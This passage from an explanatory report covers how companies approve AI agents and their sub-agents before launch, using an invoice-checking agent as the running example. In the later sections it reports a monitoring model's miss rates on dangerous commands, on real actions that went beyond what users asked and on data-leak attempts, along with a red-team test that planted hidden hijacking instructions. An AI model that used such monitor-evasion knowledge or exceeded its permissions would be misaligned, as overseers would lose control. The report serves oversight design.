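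Each model ran the benchmark only once, so small differences in the ranking mean little. All the sub-agents ran on fairly small models, and stronger models might make up for poor management. The finding about file access is more reliable because it holds for all 12 models.

### What a person approved for the 400 invoices

The invoice definition shown earlier does not let the agent hand work to others, so the company first needs a new version that does. Suppose the head of accounts approves one, and the agent divides the 400 invoices among eight sub-agents.

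| A person approved | Nobody approved |
|---|---|
| The main agent's model and prompt | Each sub-agent's model and instructions |
| A list of four tools | The tools each sub-agent received |
| Access to the invoice mailbox | The invoices each sub-agent could read |
| Permission to create sub-agents | How many to create and how to divide the work |

Dividing work among sub-agents can cause errors that aren't apparent from the main agent's definition. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice and the copies are put in different batches, neither sub-agent sees both. The same problem occurs when two invoices in different batches each match an order but together charge for more than the company bought. The main agent has to look for these cases after it collects the results, and its approved prompt may not mention them.

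The sub-agents also need less access than the main agent. They have to read invoices, look up orders and search for amendments, but the main agent can file all the reports. If the company used EffGen's default setting, all eight sub-agents could file reports too. Each could also read the whole mailbox, so a sub-agent that opened its 50 invoices would have a path precision of 50 ÷ 400 = 12.5 per cent. A rule that no sub-agent may have more access than its creator would not prevent this, because the main agent has all of that access.

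The company should also check that its confirmation rule covers calls by sub-agents. Otherwise, a sub-agent might send accounts a report that the main agent could send only after a clerk confirmed it.

### Caps on depth, number, time and spending

People cannot review each sub-agent in time, but they can approve limits in advance and have software apply them to every sub-agent, which is a form of approval by policy.

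A depth cap controls whether sub-agents can create more sub-agents. AOrchestra in effect has a cap of one, because its sub-agents do not get the Delegate operation. EffGen's default depth is three, and its prompts specify at most five subtasks per split. If every agent split its task five ways, a depth of three would produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents, compared with five at a depth of one.

The company also needs to cap the total number of sub-agents. EffGen's default limit of five applies only to sub-agents running at the same time, and the published pseudocode sets it separately for each group. EffGen also instructs the model to create at most five subtasks, but the model might not follow that instruction. For the invoice job, a firm cap of ten sub-agents in total would allow the eight batches and two repeats.

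Time limits stop a stuck sub-agent, but retries can extend the total time. By default, EffGen retries a failed sub-agent up to twice, so a five-minute limit can become fifteen minutes. A sub-agent that reaches a limit before reporting can also lose all its work, as happened in AOrchestra's command-line tests when sub-agents ran out of steps. If an invoice sub-agent stops after 45 of its 50 invoices, the main agent might assume that the five unreported invoices are correct. Ordinary code can prevent this by checking that all 400 invoice numbers have a result.

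Spending needs its own cap because costs vary widely. AOrchestra averaged 79 cents per GAIA question, but one question from the easiest level took ten attempts and cost $5.93. The orchestrator's prompt describes its budget as limited, but the firm limits are on attempts and steps. At the 6 cents per invoice assumed earlier, 400 invoices cost $24, so a $40 cap would allow some retries. The cap has to cover the whole group, because if the main agent and its eight sub-agents could each spend $40, the total could reach $360.

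These caps limit how much the sub-agents do, but a sub-agent with a payment tool could cause serious harm with its first call, so the company also has to limit what sub-agents can access. It could write one template for all invoice sub-agents that fixes the instructions and three tools and leaves only the list of invoices blank. A person could review the template once, and software could check that each new sub-agent differs only in its list and can open only the invoices on it.

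Ruan and colleagues object that predefined sub-agents take a lot of work to design and cannot cover every subtask. That is a drawback for open-ended research, where the next step depends on the last result. But the 400 invoices mostly need the same checks, so the company would lose little by using a template. The main agent could send any invoice that doesn't fit the template to a clerk.

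## Degrees of human approval before an agent goes live

When a company sets a template and caps for its sub-agents, it approves all of them without reviewing them individually. It can launch its main agents the same way, or with more or less human involvement. The four degrees below are a convenient ordering, not an industry standard.

| Degree | Who decides | On what information | When | What the company can undo |
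|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch by hand | The person who assembles the agent | What that person knows about the job and the agent | During assembly | The builder can stop and correct the agent |
| Case-by-case approval | A reviewer, after software drafts the agent | The draft and any test results | Before each launch | The reviewer can change or reject the draft before it affects anything |
| Approval by policy | The people who write the rules | The kinds of agent they expect | Weeks or months before the launch | They can tighten the rules, but must then find and recheck the agents already live |
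| Automatic launch | Software | Whatever the software needs to start the agent | On creation | Someone can stop the agent after noticing it |

At any degree, the company can stop an agent but cannot unsend its emails.

### The invoice agent at each degree

Suppose the company's standard template for accounts payable has two faults. It includes a tool that releases payments, and its prompt tells the agent to ignore differences under €5.

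An accountant who completes the template and launches the agent by hand will probably fix both, because she knows the agent should not pay anyone and that small overcharges add up. But if she forgets that suppliers sometimes bill twice, nobody else has a chance to notice before the launch.

With case-by-case approval, a builder completes the template and sends the draft to the head of accounts. The payment tool is easy to spot in a list of five tools, so the head of accounts removes it. The €5 limit is easier to miss because it is one line in a long prompt. The agent does not go live until the review is finished, whether that takes ten minutes or three weeks.

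Under approval by policy, the accounts and security teams agree in January that an agent may go live if it uses only listed connectors, has no payment tool, has a named owner and passes a test on 200 old invoices. In March, the builder submits its draft, and a program rejects it because it includes a payment tool. The builder removes the tool and resubmits the draft, which goes live as soon as it passes the test. The €5 limit goes live with it unless one of the test invoices contains an overcharge of less than €5.

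With automatic launch, the agent goes live with both faults as soon as its definition is valid. Automatic launch also includes a check, since the software rejects a definition it cannot run. Approval by policy differs because people chose its conditions to decide which agents should go live.

Under Anthropic's default setting for MCP tools, the automatically launched agent would still pause before its first payment, and a clerk would get a request to approve it from an agent that nobody had reviewed.

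### Approving an agent and approving its actions

The clerk who answers that request decides on one payment, but nobody in this case has decided whether the company should have an agent that can make payments.

Organizations also sometimes review an agent thoroughly before deployment, then let it take some actions without individual approval. For example, the finance director and the security team might spend two weeks reviewing a payment agent, then allow it to pay any matched invoice under €500 without asking.

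*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for turning an organisation's aims and duties into requirements for an agent, separates the decision to deploy an agent from the decision about how independently it may act. Deployment requires evidence that the agent works, permission under law, contract and company policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Independence is set on a five-level scale. At level 2, a person must approve each consequential external action, but the agent can retrieve information within its scope and prepare its work without asking. At level 3, it can carry out a defined class of actions without individual approval. An agent may not expand its own privileges at any level.

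Action approval at level 2 therefore doesn't cover what the agent reads. If the invoice agent's account can open the whole company's mail, the agent can read any message without the clerk's approval. The launch decision may be the only time a person considers what the agent can read.

The two kinds of approval also differ in workload. A company with 2,000 matched invoices a month would have to confirm about 95 payments every working day if it approved each one, but approving the payment agent would take one review, plus another for each significant change.

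### The user's role while an agent runs

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does while the agent works. The table applies them to checking invoices.

| Level and user's role | How the invoice agent would work | Controls the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | A clerk checks the invoice and asks the agent to look up an order | The clerk does the planning, and the agent acts only on request or with approval |
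| 2. Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the invoices between them | Both can see the progress, and either can hand work to the other |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and makes the checks, and asks the clerk how to treat a part delivery | The clerk can give detailed feedback as well as a yes or no |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone but asks the clerk to confirm each report | The agent asks before consequential actions, and the clerk can set when it must ask |
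| 5. Observer | The agent checks invoices and files reports, and the clerk can read the log | An emergency off switch |

The invoice definition shown earlier makes the clerk the approver, because `report_mismatch` needs confirmation. Changing that setting to `always_allow` would bring the agent close to level 5 with the same model and tools. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that autonomy is a design decision and does not follow automatically from capability.

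Scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Similar levels now describe driving automation. The five roles in Feng and colleagues' scale follow the same pattern, with the machine doing more and the person less at each level, although Feng and colleagues do not cite Sheridan and Verplank.

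None of the five roles determines how an agent is launched. The "user" in this framework can be another agent, so a main agent could be the "approver" for its eight sub-agents with no person involved. A company that requires level 4 should specify that the approver is human.

Feng and colleagues propose linking the levels to deployment through an autonomy certificate. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The agent would first attempt a set of tasks without help. If its success rate was too low, the testers would repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it passed. The invoice agent would fail the first attempt because it would stop at its first report, with nobody there to confirm it. It would pass once a clerk could answer, so the testers would place it at level 4.

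The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. A company's policy could make a certificate one condition of approval. The certificate would cover how much the agent involves its user, but not whether the agent checks invoices correctly.

The launch decision matters more when people approve fewer of an agent's actions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes its three highest levels as a gradual transfer of control from supervision at run time to governance set up beforehand, and finally to delegated authority. A clerk who confirms every payment may notice a bad rule in the prompt on the first day, but without that check the company has to find the rule before launch or catch it through monitoring.

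### Microsoft's two routes

Microsoft uses both case-by-case approval and approval by policy, sometimes for the same agent. In Copilot Studio, people Microsoft calls makers build agents from plain-language descriptions and ready-made connectors. Microsoft's Agent Builder, which is unrelated to OpenAI's product of the same name, is a similar tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot. Employees can find and install finished agents in a catalogue called the Agent Store.

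An agent enters the store through a review, which works roughly as follows.

1. The maker submits the agent.
2. The request appears on a list in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. According to Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026), a practitioner's guide, administrators get no notification, so the company needs another way to alert them.
3. An administrator opens the request. Microsoft lists the agent's name, description, icon and connectors as examples of what the administrator can inspect.
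4. The administrator rejects the agent or publishes it. Publishing includes choosing who may use it, which protection policies apply and which permissions it gets.
5. Employees can then find the agent in the store. The administrator can also install it for them.

When the maker of an agent built in Agent Builder updates it, the new version must be submitted and reviewed again before it reaches the store, according to Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder*. This prevents unreviewed changes from going live, as they can when colleagues are able to publish new versions of an approved agent themselves.

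Microsoft's examples of what an administrator can inspect do not include the agent's instructions or test results. An administrator reviewing the invoice agent might therefore see the connector that can release payments but not the €5 limit.

Copilot Studio agents are also approved by policy. Since 18 March 2026, Microsoft has automatically created an identity for each new agent, unless the customer opts out. The agent appears in the company's registry within seconds, with the status "Active (pre-approved via Power Platform policies)". The policies of Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio, restrict which connectors makers can use and where data can go. If a maker later adds a connector, the software rechecks the agent against the data policies, and nobody has to register the agent again.

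Approving a broad set of permissions can let an agent do more than the approver intended. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, a maker can give an agent specific actions from a connector or the whole connector, with every operation it offers. If a company's policy approves an entire purchasing connector so that agents can look up orders, an invoice agent could also get the connector's payment operation.

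An agent can go through both routes. A Copilot Studio agent is active by policy as soon as it is created, and its maker submits it for review to offer it to colleagues through the store. An invoice agent that works in the background from a shared mailbox has little need for a store listing, so its maker might never submit it. The connector and data policies would then be the main check before it starts work.

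Some reviews also happen only if a company turns them on. Microsoft warns in its security guidance that without publishing approval, a developer's agent with broad data access can reach users without any security review. A separate setting determines whether an administrator must approve new instances of an already published agent. During activation, the administrator can apply a template of security policies, in which Microsoft's default policies are locked. This combines a person's approval of the instance with standard rules that then restrict it.

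Another route gives developers more control. In a preview version from February 2026, one command published an agent and made it available to every user in the organisation. The developer needed one of three privileged roles to run the command, so the company gave a form of advance approval when it assigned those roles. Users still needed an instance of the agent to work with it.

Administrators can later block and unblock an agent, or uninstall and reinstall it. But Microsoft warns that deletion is permanent, and blocking some types of agent removes them only from Copilot Chat.

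### Letting risk set the degree

A company can require different degrees of approval for different agents. It could let low-risk agents launch by policy and send the others to a reviewer, but it would then need a way to measure risk before launch.

ARC, a framework by Liu and colleagues, scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The table shows one reasonable way to score the invoice agent.

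| Dimension | What scores 1, 2 and 3 | The invoice agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action; a person can intervene; no live oversight | Reads freely, but a clerk confirms reports | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task; a department or function; the whole organisation | Decides about one invoice at a time | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions; chained steps; a continuous loop | Treats each invoice separately | 1 |
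| Action authority | Read or advise; create or change content; carry out transactions | Files reports | 2 |
| System reach | One internal system; several; outside systems | Uses the mailbox and purchasing database | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user; a department; the whole organisation or the public | Affects the accounts department | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory; memory within a session; long-term memory | Remembers earlier steps in the same run | 2 |
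| Reversibility | Full; partial; none | Clerks can withdraw a report | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone; supervises agents; runs fleets of agents | Works alone | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public; internal or confidential; regulated or most valuable | Reads prices and bank details | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None; limited; across sessions or by inference | Does not combine data across invoices | 1 |
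| Data egress paths | Restricted outputs; several controlled outputs; outside paths | Has one reporting tool | 1 |

The total is 18 and the average is 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5. ARC then assigns a tier.

- Low risk: every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Medium risk: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Levels 3 and 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale also push a borderline agent into this tier.
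- High risk: any score is 3, or the agent is at level 5 on that scale.

The invoice agent is medium risk. Liu and colleagues say the average helps to separate low from medium risk, but under these rules it never changes the result. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and a single 2 already makes an agent medium risk, so only the highest score and the autonomy level matter.

Small changes can therefore move the invoice agent up a tier. Adding a payment tool would raise its action authority to 3, and connecting it to a supplier's agent over A2A would raise its system reach to 3. If some suppliers are sole traders and the company treats their bank details as regulated personal data, the agent is already high risk.

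Each tier has example controls. Low-risk agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Medium-risk agents need limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. High-risk agents need outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may need the board's approval before deployment.

That possible board approval is the only launch decision among the listed controls, so a company has to decide for itself which degree of approval each tier needs. It might use approval by policy for low risk, the head of accounts for medium risk and a senior committee for high risk. However, three of Liu and colleagues' seven example agents are medium risk and four are high risk. Even a simple assistant that answers questions from documents is medium risk, so a company that reserved approval by policy for low-risk agents would rarely use it.

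One of the examples also conflicts with the framework's own scale. Liu and colleagues say transaction agents can make purchases and payments, but give their example a 1 for action authority, the score for reading and advising. A payment agent should score 3, which would make it high risk instead of medium. If the framework's designers can score an agent inconsistently, two departments may well score similar agents differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that users should update the result when an agent's abilities, tools or setting change.

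They acknowledge the objection that classing an agent as high-risk for a single score of 3 is too strict and may discourage useful products. Britain's National Health Service, for example, introduced software that listens to consultations despite its high-risk features, and they say it has greatly improved efficiency. They answer that no number of low-risk features should cancel out a serious one. This is convincing for a payment tool, because an agent with no memory can still send money to the wrong account. The rule is less convincing as a way to allocate reviewers' time, since it would put a surgical robot in the same tier as an agent that queries one outside database.

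### Delegation as a level of its own

Under ARC, permission to create eight sub-agents would raise the invoice agent's control authority score from 1 to 2 and its total score from 18 to 19. The agent would remain medium risk unless someone counted eight sub-agents as a fleet.

Shajari's November 2026 proposal, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives delegation much more weight and includes a scale for trading agents.

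- A0: observe only.
- A1: analyse, recommend and propose actions.
- A2: act after a person or an equivalent outside check approves.
- A3: act alone within limits.
- A4: act alone and delegate limited authority to subordinate agents.

The invoice agent is at A2, because it files a report only after a clerk confirms it. The version that creates sub-agents does not fit the scale neatly, because it delegates, as at A4, but still needs confirmation for its reports, as at A2. Shajari says the levels are not meant to be universal and treats the right to delegate as a separate setting. In a sample configuration, a trading agent may delegate to execution agents one layer deep, but its own autonomy stops at A3. Permission to delegate does not imply that the agent may delegate on its own authority.

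Making delegation a level requires someone to decide on it explicitly. In Anthropic's format, a developer can add delegation with one field, which a reviewer might mistake for a performance setting. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that companies should treat delegation as a security matter rather than a convenience. It says that whoever delegates, human or agent, must be able to inspect what they are delegating, and that the chain of authority must lead back to a human in a form people can interpret. For the invoice job, a clerk should be able to trace a sub-agent's mistake to the sub-agent's instructions, the main agent's run and the person who approved that version.

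Shajari's proposal also lets an agent's authority change after launch. In the sample configuration, the agent can place orders of up to $20,000 alone and up to $30,000 with a person's approval. If the evidence that the agent trades safely stops applying, perhaps because the market has changed, the software limits the agent to proposing orders of up to $1,000 for human approval. Orders the agent queued under its old authority no longer go through automatically.

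The invoice agent could work the same way. If its provider replaced the model, the earlier test on 200 old invoices would not cover the new version. Software could restrict the agent to drafting reports until it passed the test again, without anyone having to repeat the whole launch decision.

Shajari tested parts of this design in a simulated trading system. The software reduced and restored authority as conditions changed, and rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. The tests did not cover whether the software enforces limits on delegation, so there is no evidence yet that the A4 controls work. Shajari has applied for patents in this area.

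### Arguments for automatic launch and individual review

The time needed for individual review grows with the number of agents. If employees create 400 agents a month and each review takes half an hour, reviewing takes 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job. Requests can also wait far longer than the review itself takes. In a July 2026 notice, *One-time cleanup of aged pending requests in All Agents*, Microsoft told administrators that it would remove requests dated before 1 June unless they acted by 20 August. Any of those requests still pending on 20 August would have waited more than eleven weeks.

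Defenders of review can argue that most of this delay comes from poor administration, and that notifications and a rule that someone must answer within two days would reduce it. A two-day wait matters little for an invoice agent that will run for three years, but it is too long for short-lived sub-agents.

Rules are also consistent. A program applies the same test whatever the time of day or the seniority of the agent's owner. But it will repeat any mistake in the rules, just as a shared template repeats its flaws, whereas a good reviewer might catch the problem in the first agent.

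Rules that check one agent at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose one agent may read suppliers' bank details and write to a shared folder, and another may read that folder and send email outside the company. Each could pass the rules, but together they could leak the bank details. Shajari leaves for future work the case where individually permitted actions combine to cause harm. A policy could compare each new agent with those already live, but whoever writes it would have to anticipate which combinations are dangerous.

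A reviewer can use knowledge that no rule contains. The head of accounts may know that the company will replace its purchasing database next month, or that one supplier always bills in two parts. This helps only if the reviewer has the relevant knowledge, and an IT administrator who sees an agent's name, icon and connectors is unlikely to know how the supplier bills. Even a knowledgeable reviewer has to read the draft carefully, and Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve actions without proper thought.

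Accountability is the other main argument for individual review. Shajari points out that companies trust employees with broad powers partly because employees have professional duties and can lose their jobs. An agent has no such duties and no job to lose, so a person has to answer for what it does. Naming an approver for each launch makes that person easy to find.

Supporters of approval by policy can reply that someone is accountable for the rules. If the head of accounts signs the January rules and accepts the remaining risk, she can answer for every agent that goes live under them. She will not have seen those agents, which is a weakness when one fails in a way the rules don't cover. But a reviewer who approves sixty drafts a day may not be able to explain them either, even though each carries that reviewer's name. When launch is fully automatic, no one is accountable in this way unless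 the company names someone responsible for the software that creates the agents.

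## What review before deployment catches and misses

A reviewer usually relies on the agent definition and the results of test runs. The table lists five things the head of accounts can check in the invoice agent's definition, each with an example of a related problem that would appear only in use.

| What to check | What the definition shows | A problem that appears only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent compares invoices with orders | Suppliers also send reminders and account statements, and the agent treats them as invoices |
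| Data | It uses a mailbox and a purchasing database | Staff start forwarding contracts to the same mailbox |
| Tools | It has three tools that read and one that files reports | The database's owner changes `get_order` so that prices include tax |
| Owner | Accounts payable is responsible | The only clerk who understands the agent changes jobs |
| Limits | A clerk confirms every report | Clerks get so many reports that they confirm them unread |

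Reading an agent's definition works best for finding things that should not be there, such as a payment tool, because the agent could pass 300 tests without ever calling it. Tests are better at finding mistakes in how the agent does its job, such as misreading part deliveries.

Other agents can cause failures that neither method finds. Suppose the purchasing department has an agent that copies the latest invoiced price into each open order. If a supplier overcharges, the purchasing agent changes the order to match the invoice. The invoice agent then compares the two and finds nothing wrong. Both agents do what their definitions describe, and each would pass its tests if tested alone.

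### What clean test runs prove

If an agent fails on a share p of invoices, its chance of passing all of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 300 tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests do not rule out 100 failures in 10,000 invoices. Lowering the bound to 10 failures in 10,000 would take 3,000 tests with no failures.

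Drug researchers use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 30 of the 300 test invoices are credit notes, the bound for credit notes is about 10 per cent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. A test that checks only whether the invoice agent filed a report would pass a report with the wrong figures.

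Small tests are often inconclusive even when the agent does well. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pass at least 85 per cent of the time. After 50 runs, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its pass rate was 78.9 per cent, which implies that it passed about 45 runs, or 90 per cent. Because the interval extends below 85 per cent, the framework's verdict is "inconclusive", and the team needs more runs before it can approve or reject the agent.

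The 3/n bound also fails if the team keeps testing until it gets a clean result. An agent that fails on 1 per cent of invoices has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean run of 300. If the team tries up to ten fresh batches and stops at the first clean one, the chance of getting a clean run rises to about 40 per cent. The bound also doesn't hold if the team corrects the prompt after a failure and reruns the same invoices, because it has fitted the agent to those invoices.

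*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. It focuses on unseen kinds because a company can fix or plan for the ones it knows. The bound remains valid however often the team checks it. An older method, the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 300 invoices reveal eight kinds of mistake and three of them occur only once, the estimate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. On records of real coding sessions, the new method gave a tighter bound than versions of the Good-Turing approach. It still requires someone to decide which failures count as the same kind.

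A small risk per attempt can also add up over many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows this for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each. If every later failure sends the agent back to the start, those results give 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of finishing stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same claim for only 10 attempts. A fraudster who sends the invoice agent one false bill after another is closer to the second case, because he keeps what he learns about which wording works.

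### Whether tests resemble real use

All these bounds assume that the tests resemble what the agent will meet after launch. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version the transport assumption and point out that the tests do not check it.

Suppose 2 per cent of real invoices cover several orders, and the agent gets every one of them wrong. If none of the 300 test invoices covers several orders, the agent can pass them all and still fail on 200 of the next 10,000 invoices, twice the supposed upper bound. Running 3,000 more tests without such invoices would not reveal the problem.

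Tests written by the builder's own model are especially likely to have such gaps, because they can share the draft's assumptions. They may also be near copies of one another, and 300 near copies provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests.

A random sample of last year's invoices avoids most of this. If the company deliberately tests more credit notes than it normally receives, it can use a version of Li and colleagues' method that corrects for a known difference between the test mix and the real one. No such correction can help with a kind of invoice that is missing from the tests. Last year's invoices also come from suppliers who were dealing with clerks, and a supplier who discovers that the agent ignores differences under €5 may change its prices accordingly.

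### How teams evaluate agents in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked teams how they build and check agents that serve real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The results below come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

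| Finding | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 |
| A model judges outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check outputs | 42% | 31 |
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 |
| People write the prompt, alone or with a model's help | 79% | 53 |
| Software optimises the prompt automatically | 9% | 53 |

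Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions of the agent. Some said building a test set took months of collecting and labelling data. One team's insurance agent gets feedback only when a mistake leads to a financial loss or delays approval for a patient's treatment.

These teams make up for limited testing by restricting the agent. Some give it read-only access or offer it only to employees, and others have an expert approve what it proposes. When the agent can take only a limited number of steps, a person sees its work before many errors can build up, so less depends on the decision to launch. An agent that runs all night without anyone checking it would need much stronger test results than most of these teams had.

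Hand-written prompts also help a reviewer, because the person who wrote the €5 limit can explain it. When a builder has drafted the prompt, there may be nobody to ask. Only 34 per cent of respondents wrote their prompts entirely by hand.

Several teams had trouble after launch when a provider released a new model, because their prompts and tests depended on the old one's behaviour. Some kept the old model running beside the new one.

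The sample is small and not random. The 74 per cent for human checking is based on 31 answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 86 per cent. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. Most respondents had experience of building agents, so the figures may not apply to an accountant using a plain-language builder.

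### When approval becomes routine

Human checks catch fewer problems if people stop reading what they approve. The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, which traditionally asked users to confirm commands before running them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched them off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

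Most commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

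The testers were not risking their own projects, and Anthropic was comparing the testers with a product it sells. Even so, it is hard to explain why the testers refused less often as a session went on, except by habit or fatigue.

Experienced users may also be supervising agents by interrupting them instead of approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and does not require approving every action.

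This evidence concerns single actions by a running agent, so it bears only indirectly on approval for launch. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that people review larger, rarer decisions more carefully. Approving one carefully drafted invoice agent is more like approving a plan, but an administrator reviewing forty similar agents in an afternoon may behave more like the testers after their fiftieth request.

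### Fewer requests, risk-based review and automated reviewers

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code can run in a sandbox, where many commands need no approval because they cannot reach anything important. An approved template has a similar effect when deploying agents, because reviewers can concentrate on the fields that were filled in.

Risk-based review sends people only the cases that need them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a way to choose those cases. A company sets a limit on errors, for example 2 per cent of the answers that go out unreviewed, and decides how sure it wants to be of staying within that limit. Experts then check answers from a pilot, and the method selects the rule that releases the most answers without review while meeting the limit. The invoice company could use this to decide which mismatch reports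 a clerk needs to confirm. The limit counts every error equally, so the company would need a separate rule for costly errors, such as a missed €40,000 duplicate.

The third remedy is to have software do the reviewing. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks risky actions in two stages. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged actions. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewing model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, of which the human testers had refused only six.

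| What the test measured | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on Anthropic employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Misses on real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% |
| Misses on invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Misses on the commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Misses on deliberately ambiguous requests, in an outside test | 128 | 81% |

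The last figure comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account that is weak evidence on its own. But a reviewer's error rate depends on the cases it reviews. The 17 per cent figure may be the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from real actions, although with only 52 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A reviewer of agent definitions could make the same mistake by treating "set up an invoice agent" as permission to include a payment tool.

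In another test, an outside firm tried to hijack Claude agents in auto mode with hidden instructions. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4 per cent if all the attempts count as independent, or about 4 per cent if only the scenarios do.

Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but it is an improvement for people who would otherwise approve every request or turn requests off.

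These error rates do not apply to software that reviews launches, but a company can measure the error rates of its own review software. It could add faulty drafts to the review queue, some with a payment tool and others with a €5 limit in the prompt, and count how many are approved. It can test human reviewers the same way. A reviewer who catches all 30 planted faults could still be missing up to about 10 per cent of similar faults.

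### What builder products disclose about safety testing

Customers often cannot tell from public information how much of this testing the maker of an agent builder has already done. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public evidence on 30 widely used agent products, 13 of them business platforms, as of 31 December 2025. It covered eight safety items for each product, such as internal test results and outside audits. It found no public information for 69 of the 104 items on the business platforms, or 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat products.

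A company with a missing entry may have done testing and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but fewer than a quarter responded.

AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* covers OpenAI's visual builder, which has since closed. It records "None found" for the risks evaluated, internal safety results and third-party testing. It also lists a Guardrails node that could check for personal data, made-up content and attempts to get round the model's rules, but customers had to add the node themselves.

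In HubSpot's Breeze, users build agents by filling in fields in prompt templates. Actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into the product but has not published the methods or results. HubSpot also holds certificates for data protection and security, but these do not show whether a particular customer's agent does its job safely.

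Customers also generally have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up, but don't describe a sandbox to contain an agent that gets past them. But some builders, such as Talkdesk's, test a draft on simulated data before launch.

Staufer and colleagues explain that the platform cannot foresee every use, while the customer cannot inspect the model. Only four of the 30 products had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Any tests a provider has published of the underlying model cannot show what happens when that model has access to the company's mailbox, purchasing database and reporting tool. Running the invoice agent on the company's own 300 invoices may be the only test of the complete system before launch.

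## How excess permissions and flawed parts pass into generated agents

An agent can pass tests on all 300 invoices and still have access it never uses. If that access came from a template, every other agent made from the template has it too. A faulty connector spreads the same way, because software that generates agents reuses whatever its templates and catalogues contain.

### A rule for safe inheritance

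Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task needs. When one agent or program creates another, the creator's own access and the company's policy should set limits as well. The rule is easiest to write if each permission pairs an action with the thing it applies to, such as reading order 4471 or emailing one particular address:

P ⊆ C ∩ L ∩ T

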